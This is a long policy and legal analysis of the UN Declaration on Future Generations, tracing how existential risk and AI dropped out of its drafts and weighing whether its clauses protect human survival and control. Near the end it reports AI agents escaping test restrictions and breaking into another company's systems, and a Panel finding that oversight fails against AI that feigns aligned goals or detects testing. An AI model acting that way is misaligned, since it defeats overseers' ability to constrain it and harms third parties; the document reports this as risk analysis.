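Leaders address future dangers most directly in the declaration's actions, where they acknowledge that governments have the main responsibility. In the first action, they pledge to use science, data and strategic foresight to make governance more responsive to "future opportunities, risks and challenges". Strategic foresight means preparing for several possible futures in a structured way instead of predicting one.

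The declaration promises "stronger anticipatory risk analyses" in its third action, but only as part of improving national and global accounting. The phrase comes between mentions of impact assessments and alternatives to gross domestic product. That placement suggests work for economists and statisticians, though the wording also allows a government to analyse the risks of AI.

The fourth action is the most relevant to disasters. Leaders pledge to invest in preparing for and responding to "future global shocks, crises and challenges", and to use planning and foresight "to avoid and mitigate risks". The word "avoid" goes further than the ninth pledge because it means preventing harm. Leaders single out only the poorest and most vulnerable for protection here, saying they should not bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Governments can decide which shocks to prepare for and how much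 to spend.

The seventh action allows the UN to advise states on how their policies could affect future generations, but only "upon their request". No action obliges a government to publish an analysis of a particular risk or to act on the findings. Leaders scheduled one review of the whole Declaration, for the Assembly session that begins in 2028.

### Words missing from the final text

The Declaration does not contain the terms "artificial intelligence", "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic", "survival", "human control" or "human oversight", and it does not describe the same dangers in other words. "Humanity" occurs once, in a principle about living in harmony with nature.

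"Risk" or "risks" occurs six times in the declaration. Leaders specify a kind of risk only in the eighth pledge, which refers to "disaster risk", and the ninth, which refers to risks associated with technology. In the preamble they recognize the "opportunities, challenges and risks faced by present generations", which is odd in a declaration about future generations.

The same leaders did use the word "existential" in the opening of the Pact for the Future.

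### The proposals of 2021 and 2022

The idea of a declaration came from Guterres's 2021 UN report, *Our Common Agenda*. According to Hale and colleagues, the report mentions "existential risk" three times and calls for an effort to "better define and identify the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face". This call was for research and did not promise prevention. Still, finm and ab (2021) saw signs of "unexpectedly strong interest from the UN" in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, a forum post for people who work on such risks. According to *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), policymakers had learned to think about the long term mainly through climate change and had neglected other extreme risks "despite their potential for catastrophic or existential impacts", a gap that the declaration might have filled.

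In June 2022 the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of the Netherlands and Fiji to collect views on what a declaration should contain. They held two consultations with states and one with other groups, received 75 written submissions, and delivered an "elements paper" on 9 September. In their covering letter, the ambassadors stressed that states had not negotiated the paper (Brandt and Prasad 2022).

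Guterres quoted the elements paper in a later policy brief, the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023). According to the quoted passage, people alive today have a duty to "halt and prevent developments" that could endanger the survival of later generations, with new technologies, climate change and conflict as the three examples. "Halt and prevent" is far stronger than "mitigate". Guterres also cited the elements paper when he reported that "some States" wanted a firm commitment to future generations, which would include identifying, managing and monitoring global existential risks. He did not name those states, but some governments, as well as UN officials and academics, were evidently thinking about existential risk.

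### The case for including existential risk

Hale and colleagues wanted a short declaration with four themes: a sustainable planet, responsible development of technology, existential risk and long-term development. Their definition of existential risk covers extinction and a collapse from which civilisation could never recover. They singled out advanced biotechnology and, in particular, powerful AI systems "not aligned with human values".

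They gave two main reasons why governments neglect such risks. First, protection is a global public good. A country that pays to prevent a worldwide disaster gets only a small part of the benefit, so each country has an incentive to spend too little. Second, people not yet born cannot object. A risk that looks small over one term of office may also be large over several lifetimes. A hypothetical risk of 0.2 per cent a year comes to less than 1 per cent over four years but about 18 per cent over a century.

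Their brief also addressed control, though in different words. They proposed understanding sustainability as protecting the "autonomy of present and future generations over their own futures". They cited a 2021 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court held that one generation must not use up so much of the country's carbon budget that later ones suffer a drastic loss of freedom. From this they drew the wider lesson that states should sustain freedoms as well as natural resources.

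### Guterres's proposal of March 2023

Guterres went further in his policy brief. He suggested that states recognize "an era of existential threats" and "catastrophic risks". He also listed sixteen possible elements of a declaration, including a commitment to "the continued existence of humanity and preservation of the human species". He based this commitment partly on Article 3 of UNESCO's 1997 declaration, but replaced the weak "should strive" with "committing".

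If states had accepted that wording, the Declaration would have included the survival part of a human-continuity commitment. It would not have named AI, but elsewhere in the brief Guterres warned that "inadequate stewardship of emerging technologies" and poor management of "extinction-level threats" could permanently compromise the welfare or survival of future generations.

He offered less on human control. Drawing on UNESCO's Article 2, he proposed that states recognize the worth of future generations' "freedom of choice". People who lost control of their future to AI would lose most of that freedom. But he did not connect the idea with AI or propose that states promise to protect that freedom.

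### How existential risk fell out

The two ambassadors leading the talks, by then from the Netherlands and Jamaica, held three dialogues in March and April 2023 and then consulted regional and other groups of states. Later that year they summarized the discussions in the United Nations' *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process for the Declaration on Future Generations*, which sets out nine principles for the declaration. The principles do not include existential risk or freedom of choice.

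The word "survival" appears once in the issues paper, in a statement that the survival and prosperity of later generations depend on "the sustainability of the planet they will inherit". The proposed response covers only environmental threats. A separate principle on technology covers closing digital divides so that countries can gain technology's benefits and "minimize and mitigate the associated risks". Another covers preparing for "future global shocks". These two principles are recognisable early versions of the ninth pledge and the fourth action.

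So the ambassadors had dropped existential risk before anyone circulated a draft of the Declaration in 2024. The issues paper gives no reason for the omission. It reports that states broadly agreed their commitment to future generations was important, but wanted more time because they were preparing for a summit on the Sustainable Development Goals in September 2023. Some proposed negotiating the Declaration after the summit so that it would fully match the outcome. The ambassadors most likely left out existential risk because they kept to what the Goals already covered, which includes digital divides, poverty and climate change but not human extinction. They may also have heard objections in the closed consultations.

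### From the zero draft to the final text

The General Assembly's president reappointed both ambassadors in October 2023, according to the UN. They issued the *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* in March 2024 and later issued three revisions. None of these drafts contains "existential", "catastrophic", "extinction", "survival" or "artificial intelligence". The table shows the wording that changed.

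| Subject | Zero draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 and final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology principle | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" technology | Adds "ethical" | Same, marked as a placeholder | "Responsible and ethical use" of technology |
| Technology pledge | Mitigate risks "in a constructive and safe manner", with a reference to the Pact and the Compact | Same | Same, marked as a placeholder | Mitigate risks; no "safe manner" and no reference |
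| What future generations should have | "Rights" to thrive | "Ability" to thrive | "Opportunity" to thrive | Same |
| Challenges and risks in the preamble | Could "compound harm to future generations" | No mention of that harm | Adds "opportunities" | Same |

The zero draft shared the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" with resolution 78/265, the UN's first AI resolution, which the Assembly adopted in the same month. States later replaced the phrase, which was the only wording that linked the Declaration to that resolution. The final text uses "safe" to describe migration, education, medicines and the world in general, but no longer technology.

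The zero draft's technology pledge included the words "as outlined in the Pact for the Future and the annexed Global Digital Compact", which referred readers to those texts for details. The United Nations' *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* kept the reference but marked both technology paragraphs "PLACEHOLDER", probably because the drafters were waiting for the outcome of the talks on the Compact. The United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* introduced new wording without the reference. As a result, the Declaration does not point to any text that explains what the "associated risks" are or how governments should deal with them.

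Successive drafts removed language on the specific rights of future generations. In the zero draft, leaders would have guaranteed the "rights of future generations" to thrive and to the highest standard of health. The United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* changed the right to thrive to an "ability", and the next revision changed it to an "opportunity" that states must ensure. The right to health lasted longer, but by the third revision it was no longer specific to future generations.

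A right gives someone a claim against a government that a court may enforce. Hale and colleagues cite judges in Germany and Brazil who had already relied on the interests or rights of future generations. Governments therefore had a practical reason to prefer softer wording, though this motive isn't stated in any published draft.

The third revision also contained a pledge to seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons", but it had been removed by September. Nuclear-armed states had an obvious motive to oppose the pledge, though negotiators may have thought it unnecessary because the Pact dealt with nuclear weapons.

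### Who objected

The drafts do not attribute changes to particular delegations, so they do not show whether any state asked for existential risk to stay out. Guterres's United Nations brief records that several delegations had reservations about his plan to give the Trusteeship Council, a UN body inactive since 1994, a new role as guardian of future generations. He dropped the plan. States also weakened his proposal for a special envoy. The second revision would have asked him to appoint one, but in the final text states only "take note" of the idea.

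Disagreement over the whole package lasted until the summit. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) describes "a series of broken silence procedures" beforehand. The day after the adoption, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, said that Russia was not bound by provisions in the summit's documents that had not achieved consensus, according to Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024). His statement gives Russia a way to disown parts of the Declaration too, but does not single out the clauses on technology or risk.

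Surasky, an outside critic, complained that the first revision mostly repeated existing promises, and that states had left out intergenerational justice and any effective representation of future people. He reported that observers called the talks on all three summit texts the least open of any UN conference in thirty years. Before the summit, the British foresight organisation SOIF published *Long-term governance*, which listed existential risks among the key considerations for the Declaration, along with climate change, emerging technologies and long-term development.

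Peace Child International made the bluntest complaint in its *Comments on the Zero Draft of the UN Declaration on Future Generations*, writing that most of the pledges had "little, if anything, to do with the existential threats" facing future generations. The youth organisation wanted states to abolish war and nuclear weapons and stop using fossil fuels by 2045, and to put the survival of the biosphere ahead of national interests. It did not list AI among the threats, and mentioned it only as a way to make global governance cheaper.

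## Whether the Declaration can be read as protecting human survival and control

The Declaration on Future Generations mentions neither AI nor extinction, but general wording often covers things it doesn't name. A ban on vehicles in a park, for example, can apply to electric scooters even if it was written before they existed. A government could likewise argue that leaders who pledged in the Declaration to reduce technology's risks and to safeguard future generations also promised to keep humankind alive and in control of its future.

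Some readers already take a similar view. The Good Lobby (2024), a European advocacy group, described the summit's agreements as a response to "pressing global existential threats" and counted unregulated AI among them. It did not cite a clause that treats AI as such a threat, and one is hard to find.

### The method for reading treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how states agreed to interpret treaties. Article 31 contains the general rule (see the commentary by Sorel and Boré Eveno, 2017, *Art.31 1969 Vienna Convention*). A reader starts in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and any annexes. The reader also considers how states have since applied the treaty, and other rules of international law that bind them. Under Article 32, the reader can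 then use the drafting history to confirm the meaning, or to help settle it if it is still ambiguous, obscure or absurd.

The Declaration is not a treaty, so these rules apply to it only by analogy. The International Court of Justice drew a similar analogy in its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo, *Unilateral Declaration of Independence*, when it held that the Vienna rules "may provide guidance" on Security Council resolutions. But it noted that states draft resolutions very differently from treaties. A reader may therefore also need to consider what delegates said at the time of adoption, other resolutions on the same issue, and later practice.

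The analogy is weaker for the Declaration. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, also drew on the Vienna rules to interpret regulations on deep-sea mining. According to *1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and Secondary Rules*, it did so because those regulations were binding and because states had negotiated them much like a treaty. States negotiated the Declaration in a similar way, but it is not binding.

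There are no agreed rules for interpreting non-binding texts. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is studying non-binding agreements between states, which the Declaration resembles. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported that some members of the Commission's drafting committee wanted one provision to cover interpretation too, but the committee limited it to how states draft and adopt such agreements. The Vienna method is still the best available, though it can only show what leaders promised and cannot make the promise binding.

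### The case for a broad reading

In the Declaration's ninth pledge, leaders promise to "mitigate the associated risks" of existing, new and emerging technologies, which plainly include AI. The ordinary meaning of "risks" has no upper limit, so it covers human extinction as well as a data leak. Leaders also promise to reduce these risks through "effective" governance. This makes up for the weakness of "mitigate", because governance that ended in human extinction would not be effective.

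The context supports this reading. The Declaration and the Compact are annexes to the UN General Assembly resolution that contains the Pact, which opens with leaders saying that they face existential risks. Three paragraphs later, they say that without renewed cooperation they "can neither manage the risks nor seize the opportunities" before them. Those risks must include the existential ones just mentioned. This gives a reader some reason to count existential risks from technology among the "associated risks" in the Declaration, especially as the Compact explicitly covers AI.

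The best argument that the Declaration protects human survival rests on its purpose. In the preamble, leaders resolve to ensure that people alive today act responsibly towards the needs and interests of future generations. Under the third principle, the opportunity for those generations to thrive "must be ensured", and they cannot thrive unless they exist. Lawyers generally prefer an interpretation that gives words some effect, and every pledge to future generations would have no effect if those generations never existed. On this argument, leaders who promised to safeguard future people's needs must also have promised to protect human survival, on which those needs depend.

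Several clauses about taking part in decisions can support a similar argument for human control. In the Declaration's third pledge, leaders promise women equal opportunities for leadership "at all levels of decision-making", and in the sixth they promise to ensure Indigenous Peoples' right to participate in decisions that would affect their rights. Under the eighth principle, persons with disabilities "of present and future generations" should be able to take an active part in decision-making. None of this would be possible if AI systems made all the important decisions, so leaders must have assumed that people would go on making them.

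### Where the argument weakens

The phrase "associated risks" covers risks of any severity, and leaders did not promise to deal with the gravest ones first, or at all. A government that taught schoolchildren to recognise online fraud would be mitigating some of the risks associated with technology. The measures listed in the pledge all spread technology, which also suggests that leaders had more ordinary problems in mind.

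The argument from the Pact's opening depends on how far the parts of the resolution can be read together. In its Kosovo opinion, the International Court of Justice read a resolution together with its annexes because the Security Council had decided in the resolution that a political solution would follow the principles in the annexes. The General Assembly made no similar decision linking the Pact's opening to the Declaration. The opening is therefore relevant context for the ninth pledge, but it does not define the risks in that pledge.

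Early drafts of the Declaration's technology pledge referred to the Compact, which would have linked the pledge more closely to AI. States removed the reference, and a delegate who opposes the broad reading can now cite that removal. But the Compact's paragraphs on AI are mostly about development and rights, so a pledge to mitigate risks "as outlined" there might have covered only those subjects. Without the reference, those who favour the broad reading can argue that the pledge covers a wider range of dangers.

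The Declaration's definition of future generations assumes that there will be inheritors, which weakens the claim that its pledges would be empty without future people. The pledges are about how future people will live, for example in good health and without poverty. They are like a couple's promise to send any children they have to a good school, which is not a promise to have children. States could keep such pledges as fully for ten million people as for ten billion, and at less expense, and if no one were born, no one would be left without the promised schools and hospitals.

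This objection is less convincing when the danger is sudden and near. Children who will be born next year have parents who are alive now, and a government that knowingly risked those parents' lives could hardly claim to be safeguarding the children's interests. The comparison with the couple is much more convincing when applied to a slow decline in population, which puts no one's life at risk.

Even if survival is implicit in the Declaration, nothing in the text ranks it above development. The preamble suggests the opposite ranking, since leaders there describe investment in peace, sustainable development, human rights and the rule of law as "the most effective way" to safeguard future generations' needs. In the Pact, they call sustainable development "a central goal in itself" and poverty "the greatest global challenge". If a company offered a government an AI system that would greatly reduce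 poverty but had a one in a hundred chance of causing human extinction, a minister who approved it could quote all three passages to defend the decision. A survival commitment would have to rule out approving such a system, or at least set a level of risk that no expected benefit could justify.

The Kosovo opinion also shows how judges may treat silence. The Security Council's 1999 resolution had no provision on Kosovo's final status, and the Court declined to read into it a ban on declaring independence. One reason was that the Council spelled out conditions for a settlement in Cyprus only 19 days later, so it evidently could set such conditions when it wanted to. A similar comparison counts against the broad reading of the Declaration, since leaders made an explicit promise about nuclear war in Action 25 of the resolution that contains the Declaration.

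The drafting history does not support the argument either. Guterres had proposed a commitment to the continued existence of humanity, but none of the 2024 drafts included it. The omission does not prove that states rejected the idea, because some may have thought it too obvious to state, but the drafts contain no evidence that they meant to include it.

A government can fairly say that the risks in the ninth pledge include extinction and loss of control, and that it intends to treat them that way, but it can't fairly accuse another government of breaking a promise to prevent them.

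### People who never exist

Philosophers have raised an objection that would apply even to a clearer promise. If humankind died out, the people who would have been born later would never exist, so it is hard to see how anyone could have wronged them. Derek Parfit called a related puzzle the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so a person born under a bad policy might not have existed under a better one and may have no complaint about it.

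Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, reply that duties to future people do not depend on knowing who they will be. Their example is the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180, whom nobody can name now, though people today can foresee some things that would violate their rights. This is a good reply if people live on under the control of AI, since Mumbai would still have residents to suffer the loss of control, but it does not help with extinction, which would leave no residents.

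For extinction, the better reply is that states can instead owe the duty to people now alive, whom a catastrophe would kill, or to humankind as a whole. *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) includes duties "to humanity as a whole" among every person's responsibilities. Another possible reply does not require a wronged party. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) describes a longtermist argument, one that gives great moral weight to the far future, based on the value that would be lost if that future never came.

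Leaders built the Declaration around the needs and interests of future generations, which is the wording most exposed to the objection. UNESCO's Article 3 largely avoids the objection by protecting the perpetuation of humankind.

### Three possible futures

How well the Declaration protects human survival and control depends on what goes wrong. The table shows how far its most relevant clauses apply to three very different outcomes.

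| Clause | AI kills everyone | People live on, but AI systems decide | People dwindle by choice and AI takes their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth pledge, on technology's risks | Applies | Applies if losing power counts as a risk | Doubtful, since people chose the outcome |
| Tenth pledge, on demographic trends | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies to the decline, not the replacement |
| First action, on foresight | Applies to planning | Applies, but could also justify the handover | Applies to planning |
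| Third action, on risk analysis | Applies to analysis | Applies if analysts look beyond economics | Applies if analysts see a risk |
| Fourth action, on global shocks | Applies, including a promise to "avoid" risks | Applies only to a sudden loss of control | Hardly applies, as there is no shock |

One expert, in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, expected that extinction might follow from a sudden "rogue AI" event or from a more gradual loss of human power. The Declaration is most useful against the sudden event. The ninth pledge and the fourth action both cover it in their ordinary meaning, and "avoid" is the right verb for a disaster that nobody could repair.

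These are real promises, but they leave the substance to each government. A government could carry out a foresight exercise, publish a strategy on emerging technology and then license an AI system that goes on to kill everyone, and until then it could fairly claim to be keeping its word. The Declaration does not mention AI, define an unacceptable level of risk, or require governments to stop a company that exceeds it.

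The Declaration offers much less protection if people survive but AI systems make the decisions. Suppose that by 2060 governments have handed their budgets, courts and diplomacy to AI, and that as a result poverty has fallen, people live longer and wars are rare. Most of the Declaration's pledges would be closer to being met than they are today. The clauses on participation would still apply, but they aim to stop some people from excluding others. A government could point out that women and men were being treated equally, since neither had any influence over national policy.

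Ministers could even cite the Declaration in favour of such a handover. In the first action, leaders promise "evidence-based decision-making" and governance that is more "anticipatory, adaptive and responsive". An AI system might well be better than a cabinet at all of these. The main obstacle is that leaders also acknowledge that governments have the primary responsibility for safeguarding future generations, but an official could say the government was meeting that responsibility by using AI. To rule this out, the Declaration would need to state that people keep the final say and can take back any decision they have delegated.

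The Declaration offers the weakest protection where the population declines by choice. Suppose each generation has fewer children, AI systems gradually take over the work and then the institutions, and the last human beings die of old age. No one has killed them, and no single event has caused worldwide alarm. The tenth pledge mentions declining birth rates, but it only commits states to cooperate in their response. One common response to an ageing population is to replace missing workers with machines. A government that did this on a large enough scale would be acting on the pledge while helping AI systems replace people.

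The Declaration does not express the idea that humankind should continue and that AI is not an acceptable substitute for it. The idea is not hard to put into words. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a campaign text with no standing among states, warns in its preamble of an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself".

States could not prevent peaceful replacement by forcing people to have children, because the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women protects the right to decide freely on the number and spacing of one's children. A commitment against peaceful replacement would therefore have to restrict what governments and companies do with AI instead. It might, for instance, rule out giving AI systems the legal power to inherit a state's institutions.

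### Whether "generations" could include AI systems

The Declaration defines future generations as generations that do not yet exist "and who will inherit this planet", without using the word "human". Engineers also speak of generations of AI models, and some people who welcome machine successors call them humankind's descendants. Someone could therefore argue that AI systems that took over the Earth would be the future generations whose interests states pledged to safeguard. On that reading, the peaceful replacement of humans by AI would be consistent with the Declaration, and trying to prevent it might even breach the Declaration.

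The rest of the text makes this reading very hard to defend. The pledges concern matters such as physical and mental health, migration and education. In the second action, leaders want to create "generations of citizens", and they end the Pact's opening by looking forward to a better future for "ourselves, our children and all the generations who will come after us". Basson and colleagues state that future generations will be the descendants of individuals, groups and peoples now living, though states have not endorsed their commentary.

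Still, the gap exists in law more widely. *Children and future generations rights before the courts* finds no authoritative definition of "future generations" in comparative constitutional law and no clear one in international human rights law. A court deciding the point today would almost certainly side with human beings. But by the time the question matters in practice, influential AI systems and companies might have an interest in a different answer. Adding the word "human" to the Declaration's definition would remove the problem.

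### The right to life

Much of human rights law is binding, unlike the Declaration. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects every human being's right to life. More than 170 states, including the United States, are parties to the Covenant. China has signed but not ratified it. Leaders say in the Pact that all its commitments are consistent with human rights law, so a reader may use Article 6 to help interpret the ninth pledge.

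The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explains what the article requires in *General comment No. 36* (2018). Its comments carry considerable weight but do not bind states. The Committee says states must protect life by law against "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private persons and companies. A state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. States must also make sure that companies based in their territory do not endanger people abroad in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

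This is a stronger basis for action on AI than anything in the Declaration. If a government had good evidence that a company under its jurisdiction was building a system likely to kill large numbers of people, the government would have a legal duty to respond. That duty would cover the system's development as well as its use, whereas in paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265 the Assembly only called on states to stop using AI that poses undue risks to rights. The Committee also considers that states should not develop autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless it has been established that their use complies with the right to life. Requiring such proof in advance would also make sense for any AI system capable of mass killing.

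The duty requires only "reasonable" measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on states, and a government could deny that extinction from AI was reasonably foreseeable. Denying this has become harder since the UN's own Scientific Panel published its findings on loss of control in 2026. The Committee mentions future generations only in connection with the environment, climate change and unsustainable development. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill people now alive, so Article 6 applies to it whether or not future generations have rights.

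Article 6 of the Covenant, on the right to life, does little to protect human control. The Committee interprets that right as including a "life with dignity", but people might have dignified lives in most respects in a world run by AI. Article 25, on the right to take part in public affairs, would be a better basis for a complaint. Neither article prevents humans from being replaced peacefully by their own choice.

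The Declaration could still have a small legal use here. According to Fife, some members of the International Law Commission's drafting committee stressed that a non-binding agreement can count as practice in interpreting a treaty. A lawyer could therefore cite the ninth pledge as evidence that states accept a duty under Article 6 to address the dangers of new technology, but the pledge is too general to add much.

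### The Charter's "succeeding generations"

The oldest relevant promise is in the UN Charter, which binds all 193 member states. At the start of its preamble, the peoples of the United Nations declare that they are determined to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". In the Pact, leaders call this their "foundational promise".

The promise is to save future people from war, so it covers AI only where AI might cause a war. In the same paragraph of the Pact, leaders say that risks to peace are taking on more dangerous forms "in traditional and new domains". Those risks could include an accidental nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning system. An AI system that killed people without any war between states would be a harder case. A lawyer might call it an attack on humankind, but the promise was written in response to the two wars that the Charter mentions next.

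The UN Charter was completed in June 1945, six weeks before the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, when few people had reason to think that humanity could destroy itself entirely. It assumes that succeeding generations will exist, as does the 2024 definition of future generations. The Charter also offers no protection against humans losing control or being replaced in peacetime.

### The Maastricht Principles

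The Maastricht Principles are the most useful text for someone seeking legal limits on AI for the sake of future people, but they do not come from states. A group of human rights experts adopted them in February 2023, after nearly six years of work. Fifty-eight people endorsed them in a personal capacity, including former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Navi Pillay. The drafters say the Principles both clarify existing law and interpret it progressively, so some passages go beyond what governments accept.

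Under Principle 17(m), a state violates the rights of future generations by "developing or using" AI systems that threaten the full enjoyment of those rights. Under Principle 19(f), a state also fails in its duty if it does not regulate, and where appropriate prohibit, scientific work, including private research, that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to those rights. Principle 9 puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, and the burden grows with the scale and irreversibility of the threat. Extinction is the largest and least reversible threat, so a company whose AI system might cause it would need extremely strong evidence that the system is safe.

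On survival, the commentary goes further than the Principles. Basson and colleagues write that certain forms of AI development "may pose serious threats to human existence". They also quote a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called for AI and robotics with far-reaching consequences for humans to remain under "meaningful human control". The control the resolution calls for is closer to human oversight than to humankind's control of its future, because the resolution aims to protect people's rights from particular technologies.

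In explaining Principle 17(m), the commentary cites the Compact, the Advisory Body's report and a 2024 Council of Europe treaty on AI, whose parties must assess and reduce risks to human rights and democracy. It does not cite the technology pledge in the Declaration on Future Generations, although it cites that Declaration elsewhere for its definition of future generations. The omission suggests that lawyers looking for ways to protect future people from AI did not find the pledge very helpful.

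The Principles would not fully cover the three outcomes. An AI system that threatened to kill everyone would clearly fall under Principle 17(m). Loss of control arguably would too, because Liebenberg and colleagues include self-determination among the rights of future generations. But they define those generations as ones that "will exist", so if people chose to be gradually replaced, there would be nobody whose rights a state had violated. Each generation must act as a trustee of the Earth for later generations, but this duty does not include ensuring that they exist.

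### A clause that would close the gaps

None of these sources, alone or together, protects humankind against all three outcomes. A clause that did so would have to name AI and each danger separately. It would need to refer to humankind rather than generations, so that no one could count AI systems as the inheritors. It would also have to prevent governments from forcing people to have children in order to keep their promise.

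The most contentious part would be a ban on replacement to which people had consented, since it would limit what later generations could decide about their own future. Palombella (2023) distinguishes what people owe to future persons in the face of fundamental threats from the imposition of irreversible choices on them. A ban on replacement could seem to be such an imposition. But later generations could repeal a ban, while nobody could undo a completed replacement, so the ban leaves them more freedom than its absence might. The following sentence is an illustration, not a proposal that any state has made:

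> *We commit to preventing artificial intelligence from ending humankind or taking its place, whether suddenly or gradually and with or without consent, to ensuring that people and not AI systems keep the power to decide humankind's future and to reverse earlier decisions, to respecting everyone's freedom to decide whether to have children, and to reporting to the General Assembly every two years on the measures we have taken.*

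## How a commitment could still be added, and what it would change

A clause like the one sketched above needs a UN document to include it and governments willing to leave it in. States will have several opportunities to agree on such a document in the next three years. These opportunities differ mainly in who writes the text and who can block it.

| Procedure | When | What it produces | Who must agree | Can it commit states? |
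|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Every year | A report, plus shorter briefs | Its 40 experts | No |
| Global Dialogue | 3–4 May 2027 | A summary of the discussion | Its two Co-Chairs | No |
| Consultations led by the 2027 Co-Chairs | Before the Compact's review | "Common understandings" on priorities | Governments | Not directly |
| Review of the Compact | 2027–28 session | Whatever outcome states choose | Every state, if they keep to consensus | Yes, politically |
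| Review of the Declaration | 2028–29 session | Whatever outcome states choose | Every state, if they keep to consensus | Yes, politically |
| New Assembly resolution | Any session | A resolution | A majority of states voting | Yes, politically |
| Security Council resolution | Any time | A resolution | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Yes, legally |

### A Panel that may warn but not prescribe

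In the Compact, leaders promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly set the terms for both in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Their job is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year, and they can add thematic briefs when they see a need.

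"Non-prescriptive" means the Panel leaves the choice of policy to governments. The Panel could report that nobody can reliably stop a certain kind of AI system and compare what different safeguards would achieve, but it could not recommend that states promise to keep AI under human control.

The UN's climate science body, the IPCC, works under a similar rule, but governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The Assembly gave governments no such role in the AI Panel's reports, so a delegation cannot strike out a sentence about loss of control, but including one would not mean that any government had accepted it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such a body must balance political legitimacy and scientific credibility, because it loses its authority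 if it lacks either one.

The Panel has already lost some political support. The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Associated Press.

States also kept the Panel away from military AI, and they tightened this limit as they negotiated. A June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) only recalled that the Compact's commitments were in the non-military domain. In the next draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The 17 July draft extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and states kept that wording.

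The UN General Assembly had set the opposite limit in its 2024 resolution on military AI, which "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". So neither process has a mandate to follow an AI system that moves from civilian to military use.

Resolution 79/325 mentions human oversight once, as a topic for the Dialogue. It does not contain the terms "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic", "survival" or "human control". The Panel can still study all of these subjects in civilian AI, because its mandate covers "risks" without listing any.

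### What the Panel has found

In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. Present oversight does not deal robustly with AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims, secretly pursue other goals, or recognise when someone is testing them. The Panel adds that developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the Panel thinks it makes loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control.

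In the Compact, leaders promised to promote "robust human oversight". According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement that makes clear when people should intervene, what they must be able to reverse and who answers for the result. Placing a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve outcomes. If the Panel is right, nobody can yet measure whether a government has kept the Compact's promise.

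The executive summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes" but does not mention extinction. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. When a danger is irreversible, this dilemma is a reason to make a commitment before the science is settled, though the Panel does not draw that conclusion.

In July, the Panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as possible subjects for its briefs. Its first brief instead covered an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI got around their restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel released the brief on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York.

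The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines control as lost when people have no dependable way to "direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. This definition concerns particular systems, not humankind's control of its future, so a state could accept everything in the brief and still see no need for a commitment about that future.

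The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. According to the Panel's web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief gives no probability or date and reviews options "rather than issuing recommendations".

About two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats a failure of company oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. Their objection has some merit, since the Panel itself says that the companies overlooked basic cybersecurity. But liability doesn't remove the danger, because a company with more reason to control its AI agents may still not know how. The criticism is more useful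 as advice on drafting. A clause about "AI systems" escaping control should also hold someone accountable for building them.

### The Geneva Dialogue and the "common understandings"

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days. Its purpose, set by states, is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. States also gave it seven subjects, and one of them, the "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems, repeats the Compact's wording almost exactly. The meeting ends with a summary that its two Co-Chairs write and governments do not negotiate.

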